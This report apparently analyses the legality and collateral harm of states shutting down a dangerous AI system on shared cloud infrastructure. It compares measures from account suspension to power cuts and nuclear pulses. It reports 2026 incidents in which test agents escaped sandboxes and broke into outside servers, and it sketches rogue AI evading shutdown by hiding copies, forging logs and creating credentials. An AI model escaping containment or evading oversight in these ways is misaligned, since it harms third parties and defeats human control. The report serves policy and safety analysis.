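# Disabling a dangerous AI system on shared cloud infrastructure: necessity, proportionality and harm to other users

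## How a dangerous AI system comes to share machines with hospitals and banks

A disabling measure is any act meant to stop an AI system by interfering with the machines, network or power it depends on. It may be as small as suspending one customer's account or as large as cutting power to a whole data center. International law applies when one state takes such a measure against machines in another. The law is harder to apply when the same building also serves people unconnected to the AI system, which is common because hospitals, banks and government offices rent computing from the same commercial providers as AI developers.

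In this report, the acting state is the state that takes a measure to disable the AI system, and the host state is the state where the data center is located. A third state is any other state whose people or institutions use the data center and may suffer when it stops. A narrow measure affects only the accounts or machines that the AI system uses, while a broad measure also cuts off other users. Collateral harm is harm to people, services or data other than the AI system.

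### How a commercial cloud is built

A cloud provider owns buildings full of computers and rents out their capacity, often by the second. Its customers, called tenants, seldom see the hardware. They use virtual machines, which are programs that imitate complete computers, each with its own operating system and portion of memory and disk. One physical server can run many virtual machines, and a layer of software beneath them stops each from reading the others' memory. A clinic's appointment system and a retailer's website can therefore run on the same server without either tenant knowing.

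Cloud providers group their buildings so that one accident does not stop all their services. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider, divides its cloud into regions, each a physical location, and divides each region into availability zones. AWS's *Availability Zones* describes a zone as one or more data centers with their own power and network connections. Zones in a region are up to about 100 kilometers apart, far enough to keep a flood or a failed power supply from hitting two at once but close enough to keep copies of data in step within milliseconds. They draw on separate substations and share no generators or cooling equipment. A tenant can survive the loss of a zone if it pays to run its service in two zones or keeps a working backup elsewhere, but otherwise its service goes down with the zone.

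The provider runs all this through management software called the control plane. When a tenant orders a virtual machine, the control plane finds a physical server with room, attaches network and disk, issues credentials and sets the access rules, as AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains. It can also change or delete the machine later. The machines and storage that do the tenants' work form the data plane, which AWS keeps separate and deliberately simpler. Capital One, a bank that builds on Amazon's cloud, notes in *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* that running machines carry on even if the control plane fails. An attack that disables the control plane therefore leaves a dangerous AI system running and destroys the most precise tool for stopping it.

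Such an attack could also spread further than a power cut. The zones in a region have separate power supplies, but they share regional control systems, identity services and the directory that turns names into network addresses, as the analyst firm theCUBE Research pointed out after an outage that crossed zone boundaries. A fault in any of these shared systems can affect every zone at once.

### What an AI system shares with its neighbors

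Most tenants' work runs on general-purpose servers with ordinary processors. Large AI models need accelerators, chips such as graphics processors that perform many multiplications at once. Providers install accelerators in clusters, often eight to a server, and link the servers with a dedicated high-speed network because developers spread one large model over many chips. The clusters use far more electricity per rack than ordinary servers and need stronger cooling, so providers often put them in separate rows or halls, and sometimes in separate buildings.

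The physical machine is the layer that an AI system is least likely to share with other customers. A developer running a large model normally takes whole accelerator servers, so a hospital's virtual machine will rarely sit on one of them. The two may or may not be in the same data hall. The site's electricity supply, backup generators and fiber links usually serve both accelerators and general-purpose servers, and the control plane, the software that manages the machines, serves the entire region. A provider can use the control plane to stop one tenant's machines and leave the rest running, but someone who cuts a cable or opens a breaker at the edge of the site cannot single out one tenant.

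Even the machines are not fully separate. Many AI systems now work as agents, carrying out long tasks by running programs and using other software. The accelerators compute the agent's next step, but another computer has to execute it. OpenAI runs its models' actions in sandboxes, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. In a commercial cloud, such virtual machines can share general-purpose servers with other tenants. Copies of the model may also be in storage that many tenants use. If someone stops the accelerators, the agent takes no further steps, but any program it has already started elsewhere may keep running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that a company can turn off individual servers, but a strong AI system runs across several computers and has no single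 off switch.

### Loss of control, and the incidents of 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think it implausible, while others take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction. Loss of control would require a system that is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and has been deployed where it has the opportunity to do so. Cloud access can add to that opportunity, because a system that can create new computing resources has a way to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

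*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, uses a looser definition of loss of control. It includes any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. The study also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. The narrower definition is more useful for the legal question, because a state could hardly justify cutting off a hospital to stop a system that its developer can still halt with a command. But it is harder to apply on a shared site, where harm to other tenants may be much of what makes control "extremely costly" to regain.

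In February 2026 the same Report judged that AI systems could not yet sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require, and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud machines. Part of that judgment was soon out of date. During tests of hacking ability in July, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also took control of a customer's application on Modal, another AI cloud, which gave them a base for later attacks. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents were running commands on Hugging Face machines on July 11, and the alert that led to their discovery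 came on July 19. OpenAI then began stopping the test runs and quarantined the main model's weights, the files of numbers that define it.

Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found cases with a simpler cause. It had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in the hour or so before its removal. The model had first tried and failed to get a phone number for the registration, then found an email provider that did not require one. In another case, a model broke into a company's application and stopped once it recognized that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. In a later analysis, Anthropic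 added a fourth incident and reported that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. It found no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in the same month, during tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, and the institute has found no resulting real-world harm.

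In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, an article for TIME, Booth (2026) reported that observers called the OpenAI case the first real instance of loss of control. The case does not meet the Report's definition of loss of control, because OpenAI regained control by ending its own tests. Booth added that the immediate consequences were limited, but could have been much worse if the same behavior had occurred inside a hospital or a power grid.

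These incidents show that an AI system can reach other people's machines by breaking in, as well as by renting space beside them. An AI system in a commercial cloud could break into its neighbors' accounts, and a measure aimed only at the developer's account would then miss anything the system had left in theirs. A government might have to consider acting against someone else's data center if a model copied itself to outside machines and kept running there after its developer shut it down, but none of the three organizations reported such a case.

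### Why a shutdown abroad needs a legal justification

The machines in a data center fall under the authority of the state where they are located, whoever owns or rents them. Another state's officials may breach the host state's sovereignty if they enter the site or shut down machines remotely without its consent. If they use force, they may also breach the United Nations Charter's ban on force. States disagree about remote operations that cause no damage, and a few, including the United Kingdom, have denied that sovereignty alone forbids them. A measure that stops hospitals from operating is much harder to defend on that basis.

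Emergency planners have recognized the problem but mostly have not addressed it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the Report's definition and proposes containing a runaway system through the infrastructure it depends on, including data centers, networks and power. Under the plan, catastrophic collateral damage is acceptable in the worst class of incident if the alternative is an existential outcome. Gruetzemacher sets the geopolitics aside, noting only that a response to a system entrenched around the world will need either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty. The plan does not address whether one state may lawfully accept such damage on behalf of another country's patients.

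Consent is the simplest answer. A host state that has validly agreed to a measure has no complaint so long as the acting state stays within the agreement. Without consent, the acting state has to rely on some other ground:

- self-defense, if it faces an armed attack;
- a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful but non-forcible act by an injured state to make a wrongdoing state comply with the law;
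- the plea of necessity, an excuse for breaching an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules on countermeasures and the plea of necessity in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. Courts and governments largely accept these rules as customary law. During an armed conflict, the law of armed conflict governs what each side may attack, and human rights law may protect the people who lose a service. Each of these bodies of law limits harm to others differently, so the same power cut may be lawful under one and unlawful under another.

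### An invented example

The following case and its figures are invented. A dangerous AI system is running on 4,000 accelerators, housed eight to a server in 500 servers, at a commercial site in host state H. The site also serves hospitals in H and in third state T, a bank in T, and a registry belonging to the government of third state G. Acting state V wants to stop the system and has three options.

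| V's option | Type of measure | Chance of stopping the AI system | Expected deaths among other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI system's machines through the provider | Narrow | 70% | 0 |
| Cut the site's connectivity | Broad | 90% | 20 |
| Cut the site's power | Broad | 95% | 60 |

"Expected deaths" is an average weighted by probability. A figure of 20 could mean a near certainty of about 20 deaths or a one-in-ten chance of 200. The count excludes both deaths the AI system itself might cause and losses other than deaths, such as missed payments at the bank in T or damaged records in G's registry.

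If V cuts the site's connectivity instead of working through the provider, its chance of success rises by 20 percentage points, but 20 more people are expected to die. Cutting the power instead of the connectivity raises the chance by only 5 more points and adds another 40 expected deaths. The patients at risk are in H and T, and T is involved in the crisis only because its hospitals rent computers at the site.

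## Ways to switch off an AI system, from one account to a whole region

In the invented example, acting state V chooses among three measures, but a government could in principle do much less or much more, up to setting off nuclear explosions at high altitude to wreck electronics across whole countries. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that measures at each technical level can be precise or blunt. A network operator can block one address or cut the links between many, and a site operator can disconnect one chip or the whole data center. The person with the technical means to act may be neither the AI system's developer nor its owner.

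The times in this table are rough, and they assume that whoever controls the switch has already agreed to use it.

| Measure | Who else loses service | Speed | Reversible? | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts and keys | The developer's own customers | Minutes | Yes | Provider or developer |
| Stop machines through the control plane | Anyone else using those machines | Minutes | Yes, apart from unsaved work | Provider |
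| Isolate a cluster | Other tenants in the cluster | Minutes to hours | Yes | Provider or site operator |
| Disconnect the site | Every tenant at the site | Minutes to days | Yes | Site operator, or every carrier that serves it |
| Cut the site's power | Every tenant at the site | Minutes to days, depending on backup power | Mostly, though some data and equipment may not recover | Site operator; a utility alone may not be enough |
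| Destroy the site | Every tenant at the site, for months or longer | Immediate once an attack succeeds | No | Nobody's, if the acting state uses force |
| Shut down the internet in a region or worldwide | Everyone who depends on it there | Hours to days, and probably incomplete | Mostly | Many network companies, often in several states |
| High-altitude electromagnetic pulse | Everyone who depends on electricity or electronics in the area | Immediate for each explosion | No, where equipment burns out | Nobody's, but other nuclear powers might retaliate |

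### Accounts, keys and machines

A key is a secret string of characters that a program uses to prove it may access a service. Once a provider suspends an account and revokes its keys, an AI system can no longer use them to rent machines, read stored files or call other services. But the system may hold other keys. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper on shutdown powers in the United States, describes a hypothetical case in which a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented capacity. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's own verified billing arrangement, so nobody has a complete list to revoke, and it gives the firm false logs. The model's original developer cannot step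 in because the license gave it no control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

Stopping the machines avoids some of this, because a halted machine cannot use any credentials. The provider can keep the disks so that investigators can examine them and the tenant can restart later. In the invented example, V would ask the provider to stop only the 500 accelerator servers, which would miss any programs the system had left on other machines.

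If the provider cannot tell which machines in a group are affected, it can isolate the whole group by blocking all traffic in and out. The AI system keeps running and keeps any access it has within the group, but it cannot send instructions or copies of itself outside. Isolation also takes any other tenant with machines in the group offline, so it is a narrow measure only if the AI system has the group to itself.

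Hugging Face used measures of this kind in July 2026. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's security team and AI agents stopped the intrusion on its machines, and had begun containment before OpenAI's staff made contact. Because Hugging Face operated the machines, it needed no court order or consent from another state. A foreign government that discovered the same intrusion would first have had to persuade someone with access to the machines to act.

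### How AI companies plan to stop their own systems

The same incident shows that even when an AI system can be stopped in minutes, much more time can pass before anyone stops it. Axios reported that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, two weeks before the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI failed to act on that and several other warning signs.

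OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to an alarm. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI told Axios that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, and that it aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In its account of the incident, OpenAI explained that safeguards have to work at the speed of the agents. For other tenants, an early automatic stop may prevent the need for a broad measure, but it also leaves no time to check who else depends on the machines.

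Anthropic has put more effort into testing whether its monitors notice sabotage than into automatic shutdown. Axios reported that, of 40 simulated attacks designed for these tests, the monitors missed half in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. These results give little reason to rely on detection alone. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company whose software connects other programs, sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the shutdown holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can only be true of credentials the product manages, and the agent in the Brown paper had created its own.

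Some proposals would build an off switch into the chips. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a center for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, described one to Hall for the *Scientific American* article *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Each data-center chip would wait for a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if none came. This could, in principle, switch off one AI system's hardware without cutting the building's power. But a company may not want to use any of these tools. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, told Hall that the incentives "are just not aligned to use a kill switch if you had one", since a company that shuts down its system loses money and falls behind its competitors.

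Governments have not settled whether to require developers to keep a way to shut down their AI systems. A bipartisan bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. It was still in committee in September 2026. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch that month (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the American proposals do not make clear who would give the order, what it would switch off or when it would be justified. Colgan and colleagues think the proposals do address who should decide, but fault them for neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

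### Disconnecting a site or cutting its power

Disconnecting an entire site is easy if its operator helps. "You literally unplug a cable," Vermeer told Hall. It is much harder without the operator, because a large data center has connections to several carriers and anyone cutting it off from outside has to reach all of them. If they miss one connection, the AI system can still communicate. Colgan and colleagues add that the legal powers to compel so many private companies in the United States are unsuited to the task, untested, or both.

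Disconnection leaves every machine running. The hospitals' records in host state H would stay intact on their disks. Doctors could open them again soon after the carriers restored service, but until then only people inside the building could reach them. The AI system would also keep running, and it could still reach other machines on the site's internal network, though nothing outside the site.

A power cut also stops the computation, but only if the data center's backup batteries and generators stop too. Gottlieb reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* that when a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025, the data centers it served ran on backup power for several days. The following summer, the US Energy Department told data centers on the East Coast to switch to their generators during a heat wave and leave grid power for residents' air conditioning (Hale,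 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). So if V persuaded H's electricity company to disconnect the site, the AI system might keep running for days, while nearby homes and clinics on the same line, which may have no generators, could lose power at once. To stop the machines, V would also need someone to shut off the backup supply, and that person could probably have stopped the AI system's own servers instead.

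The host state may also lack the legal power to act quickly. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities in the US could quickly and lawfully cut off an AI system's electricity. The realistic route is a court order, which takes time. *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (Heatmap News, 2026) notes that the system might have copied itself elsewhere by then. Colgan and colleagues consider only the United States, but the same difficulty could arise in any country without emergency powers written with AI in mind. H's government might consent to a shutdown, which would settle the matter between states, and still be unable to order its own electricity company to carry it out.

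V could bomb or sabotage the site without the operator's help or a court's permission, and the generators could not then keep the AI system running. But V would be unable to restore the other tenants' service within days, and would destroy any data they had stored nowhere else. People working in the building could die, as well as any patients who lost care.

### Measures against a system that has spread worldwide

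Shutting down a site helps only if someone knows which site to shut down. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines a case in which that knowledge is no longer enough because a rogue AI is assumed to have spread around the world or to be likely to. The paper also assumes that officials have judged the AI a likely, imminent and catastrophic danger to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government. It then considers three options that the United States might use alone, at short notice and with global reach: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools released against the rogue system.

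Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting power to data centers. The paper also excludes attempts to deter or persuade the AI, along with missile strikes and microwave weapons, which would be hard to use on a global scale. Its pessimistic conclusions therefore do not apply to local shutdowns. Vermeer says the omitted options are likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy, and suggests that officials who can identify the targets might cut power to a group of data centers or a region instead of using a nuclear pulse.

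**Internet shutdown.** The internet has no central switch. Vermeer considers its routing system, naming system and physical connections. Many companies control the routing system, which directs traffic between networks, and most of the largest are probably outside the United States. Control of the naming system, which turns names into numerical addresses, is more concentrated. Twelve organizations run its root servers, and nine are headquartered in US territory. But computers worldwide keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. The physical network includes more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer judges it impossible to disconnect all of this in any useful time.

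Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI system, because it would cut the links between machines but leave existing copies running. A capable system might also find ways around it, by using numerical addresses directly or by setting up routes through machines it controlled. People would still have to find and delete every copy, without the internet to coordinate the work. Meanwhile, banks, traffic control, public safety services and industrial plants would lose connections they depend on. A regional shutdown is more practical, since a government can give orders to the carriers in its own territory. But it has no such authority over carriers elsewhere, and the system could keep using computers inside the region.

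**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere releases a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion produces a field above 75% of the peak strength over about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or about 15 million square kilometers, at that strength would therefore take about 150 explosions. Vermeer presents this as an extreme, hypothetical example. Fewer explosions would be enough if the targets were only a country's data centers, or if a weaker field did enough damage. The attacker would also have to space the explosions out, because the ionized atmosphere needs time to recover between them.

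The option makes sense only if four assumptions hold:

- The pulse really disables the equipment the AI needs. That is doubtful, because buildings weaken it. Metal siding and a lack of windows, for instance, cut the field inside to about a tenth.
- The United States has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them.
- The damage hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to fight back. A system that survived on shielded machines or restored itself from backups would face a population without electricity.
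- Other nuclear powers do not take the explosions for a first strike and answer in kind.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold. The pulse is also the worst measure on the list for uninvolved users, because it might disable the power lines that serve every hospital in the region while sparing the AI system's servers in their windowless buildings.

**AI tools.** The last option is software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. One version would use up the processing capacity that the rogue AI needs, and another, which Vermeer calls hunter/killer AI, would find and delete it. Vermeer rates these tools as more likely to work than the alternatives, but highly speculative. To compete with a rogue system, a hunter/killer AI might need so much independence that its makers could lose control of it too. It would also enter computers in many countries without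 their owners' permission.

### Copies that outlast the shutdown

Less extreme plans also depend on where the copies are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an initial list of what authorities would need for an emergency shutdown. The list begins with finding the hardware running the AI, which could be very difficult or effectively impossible. Authorities would also need to slow its spread, for example by having cloud companies and online banks check their customers' identities more strictly. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains would need fail-safes so that one failure did not set off others. The last-resort shutdown measures on the list are technically fairly simple while the AI stays inside data centers. Once it has spread to personal computers, Barnett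 and colleagues are unsure that anyone could shut it down, and they suggest research into grid shutdowns, electromagnetic weapons and widespread cyber weapons.

Gruetzemacher, who was a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, separates containment from the later work of "threat neutralization" because officials who restore power and networks before removing every copy return to where they started. A hostile system could split its weights across many consumer devices before the shutdown and leave behind a small program that monitored the news and reassembled the system when reports showed that the emergency measures were easing. Leaving the networks off indefinitely or replacing the equipment would be a sure remedy, but Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would do either short of a near-existential disaster.

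Suppose, in the invented example, that the percentages for V's options apply to the system at the site in H, and that there is an even chance of a working copy elsewhere that none of the options can reach. V's chance of ending the threat falls by half, to 35% if it works through the provider, 45% if it cuts connectivity and 47.5% if it cuts power. The expected deaths stay at 0, 20 and 60. Cutting power instead of working through the provider now raises V's chance by 12.5 percentage points rather than 25, with the same 60 expected deaths. Stopping 4,000 accelerators could still be worthwhile, because the remaining copy would have less computing power and V would gain time, but working through the provider brings the same benefits whenever it succeeds.

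### Gruetzemacher's three classes of emergency

Gruetzemacher sorts emergencies into three classes by how much infrastructure the response would restrict. Class 0 covers local steps, from closer monitoring and isolating particular systems to disrupting a single data center. In Class 1, authorities close computing clusters or entire cloud regions, divide or shut down networks, and disable autonomous robots. In Class 2, they shut down critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including power and production, which could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. To justify this nearly certain catastrophe, the danger from the AI would have to be even greater. Gruetzemacher therefore requires extremely confident verification and approval at the highest political level, but concedes that officials may be unlikely to become that confident quickly.

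The plan also distinguishes accidents from hostile systems. If several AI systems enter a harmful feedback loop by accident, automatic circuit breakers can separate them and operators can reset them afterwards, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. If a system is resisting containment, people should authorize each step up the scale and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm would itself cause the catastrophe.

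These classes measure the extent of a shutdown and give little guidance on who it harms. A data center serving only one AI developer and a data center serving hospitals in two countries both count as single facilities. All three of V's options would fall into Class 0, the mildest, although one is expected to cause no deaths among other users and another is expected to cause 60.

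## What happens to essential services when a data center fails

In the invented example, acting state V expects 20 deaths among other users if it cuts the site's connectivity and 60 if it cuts the power. A real government would have to base such figures on past failures, most of them accidents. Companies and governments have recorded how long their services were down, often to the minute, and which ones they lost, but hardly anyone has counted the patients injured as a result.

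### How long services stay down

The closest parallel to V's power cut is an accident in London on October 20, 2026. A fault in an underground cable cut the main electricity supply to a Google data center, according to Haranas (2026) in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*. The backup generators didn't start because faulty control logic misread a voltage signal, the German trade site speicherguide.de reports in *Google Cloud* (2026). One of the three availability zones in Google's London region went offline. The outage lasted 7 hours 52 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud's London Region* (2026).

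During an outage in Google's europe-west2 region, services took almost three more hours to recover after the company reported, about five hours in, that it had dealt with the power problem (incident log, *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region*, 2026). A Google zone in the Netherlands was down for 14 hours 55 minutes after power and cooling failed at one data center (ServerNews, *Зона недоступности*, July 2026).

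Software faults have caused outages at least as long. On October 19 and 20, 2025, an automated system at AWS erased the network addresses of an important database service in Northern Virginia. Engineers restored them in just over two and a half hours, but the whole event lasted about 14.5 hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Microsoft's outage of November 12 and 13, 2026 lasted more than 24 hours and disrupted email, Teams and many other services. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect. Users in 74 countries and territories reported problems within about an hour, according to Spiker's *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (2026).

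The slowest recovery followed a fire on September 26, 2025 at South Korea's National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs computers for ministries and local governments. The fire destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine's *south korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. A week later, only 110 of the 647 were working again, Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery* (2025) reported, so at least 441 of the systems that staff had shut down were still off. After almost four weeks, the government had restored 450 services, according to w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025), which gives the total as 709 rather than 647. V could expect a faster recovery if it cut the power without damaging the building, but it could not assume that an orderly shutdown would be easy to reverse.

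### Inconvenience, money and lost data

The largest numbers reported for outages usually measure inconvenience. *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Downdetector, a website that collects reports of faults, logged 6.4 million reports from the United States in one week of November 2026, when Microsoft, Apple, the bank Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration all had outages. These reports don't show how severe a fault is. During the London outage, Downdetector showed problems at Royal Mail, but the company told Reuters that it was delivering letters and parcels as usual (KSL, *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*, 2026). The digital bank Revolut had trouble with card payments and cash withdrawals, but said customers' money and data were safe.

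Financial losses are easier to compare but hard to estimate. For the July 2024 failure caused by the security company CrowdStrike, DHInsights cites estimates of $5 billion to $10 billion for Fortune 500 companies and close to $2 billion for health care. Reuters' *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026) describes delays at trading firms and disrupted airline communications during the Microsoft outage. Claims Journal (2026), an insurance publication that carried the same story, put insured losses from that outage at $100 million to $700 million, a wide range that excludes uninsured losses.

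Compensation can cover financial losses but can't restore files that had no copy. The fire in Daejeon destroyed the G-Drive, a storage system holding 858 terabytes of officials' work. About 191,000 civil servants in 74 agencies lost the documents they had saved there, Asia Business Daily reported. Officials said they had not backed up the drive because of its large capacity and low performance. Third state G could lose its registry in the same way if V destroyed the site.

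### What hospitals lose, and whether patients die

The most detailed measurements of how an outage affects hospitals come from the CrowdStrike failure. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers, and staff had to repair each one by hand. Large medical centers canceled elective surgery, and several of the biggest US laboratory companies had delays or could not process results. The American Hospital Association reported in *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption* (2024) that affected hospitals switched to downtime procedures, the manual routines staff use when computers fail.

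Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, were already scanning hospital networks from outside to detect ransomware when the CrowdStrike outage occurred. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) compares the day of the outage with the two weeks on either side. The researchers detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 failed services whose purpose they tried to identify, they classed 239 (22%) as patient-facing, including patient records, medical scans and fetal monitoring, and 169 as operational, such as staff schedules. About 58% of hospital services recovered within 6 hours, but 8% were down for more than 48 hours.

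Tully and colleagues counted machines that stopped responding to outside scans, but did not measure what happened to patients. Some of those records systems may still have worked inside the hospital. The data came mostly from hospitals using one brand of records software, and the method is weaker at detecting cloud-hosted services, the kind V's broad measures would stop. The CrowdStrike update also crashed hospitals' own computers. If a distant data center failed, those computers would still work, but staff could not reach any records or programs stored only there.

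*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared hospital records from the week of the 2017 ransomware attack on England's National Health Service (NHS) with a baseline. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, and their emergency admissions fell by 4%. Total activity across the service did not change significantly, so some of these patients may have gone to other hospitals. The fall in admissions therefore does not measure how many people were harmed.

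Another study linked the same attack to deaths. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* examined whether hospitals did better when they could share data with family doctors, and found no association between data sharing and mortality. But hospitals affected by WannaCry had a higher mortality index in 2017 (coefficient 7.3, 95% confidence interval 3.4 to 11.1). The index compares a hospital's deaths with the number expected for its patients. This is weak evidence that the attack killed people, because the analysis covers a year and the attack took up a small part of it. Hospitals with badly maintained computers may also have had other, unmeasured problems.

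Ransomware usually disables a hospital for much longer than a cloud outage does. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* gives an average of more than 24 days of downtime procedures after a successful attack. The effects of ransomware on patients may therefore be a better guide to the effects of V destroying the site than to those of a power cut lasting a few hours.

Harm can also reach hospitals whose own computers are working. Tully and colleagues cite studies that associated ransomware attacks with disruption in neighboring emergency departments, and with the number and outcomes of cardiac arrests at nearby untargeted hospitals. An estimate of harm in the example should therefore include patients at hospitals that rent nothing at the site but would take in people from those that do. Tully and colleagues accept that downtime raises the risk of error, but say researchers lack outcome data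 that generalize from one failure to another.

### How a failure spreads to services elsewhere

A service can stop while its own machines are still running if it depends on a login, payment or naming system at the failed site. The AWS outage of 2025 began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Copies of an automated program were updating DynamoDB's entry in the naming system. One copy, which was running unusually slowly, replaced a new list of addresses with an old one, and another copy then deleted the old list as out of date. Programs that looked up the database in the affected region could no longer find it.

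The software that manages AWS's physical servers was one of them. It has to check in with each server every few minutes, and a server that misses its check-in cannot receive new virtual machines. When the database came back, so many servers had to register again that the attempts timed out and piled up. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers needed about three hours to clear the backlog. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, but new ones started without working network connections, which caused further failures in the systems that distribute traffic.

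The failure also affected customers outside Virginia. Some could not log in to AWS's management website for other regions. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region who used one common type of login could not run queries in Redshift, a data analysis service, because Redshift relied on a system in Virginia to check those logins. Callers to businesses that used Amazon's call-center service heard busy tones or silence. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reported that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

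A data center failure can also disrupt payments in other countries. During the London power failure, Revolut listed 27 partially unavailable services in Singapore, according to EconoTimes. In the example, a hospital in T could store all its records in T and still be unable to open them if the company that provides its login system rented machines at the site in H.

### Why backups and standby systems fall short

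A backup is a spare copy of data, while failover is a switch to standby machines that keep a service running. South Korea had backups for 95 of the 96 systems destroyed in the data center fire, but failover for none of them. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reported that server disaster recovery coverage at the center was 4.3%. Days after the fire, the government had restored 20 of the 36 services it ranked as most essential, according to Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (2025).

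Standby capacity may also be too small for an emergency. In London, the zones that took over the failed zone's work became overloaded, which prolonged the outage. Google advised customers to move to another zone or region "if feasible", but a hospital that had made no preparations could hardly do so during the failure.

Automatic failover can make an outage worse. At AWS, health checks wrongly marked working machines as faulty, and the failover system took them out of service until engineers turned off automatic failover. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned, but then blocked legitimate customers because a system that held account details was returning invalid data. Before the 2026 outage, Microsoft tested its software on less powerful machines and with a different mix of traffic, so it missed the defect. Failover did help AWS customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB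 databases in other regions. They could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed.

### Why nobody has a full list of the essential services

V could ask the provider who else uses the site, but the provider's records list account holders and may not show what their machines are for. A clinic might buy appointment software from a small firm that rents its machines through a reseller, and the account might be in the reseller's name only. The clinic itself may not know which data center it depends on.

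The San Diego researchers had the advantage of starting from hospitals' own network addresses. Four of them visited websites, searched page code and checked network records, but they still classed 631 of the 1,098 failed services as either irrelevant to patient care or impossible to identify. The team knew of no public or private organization that could track in near real time which parts of the US health care network were working.

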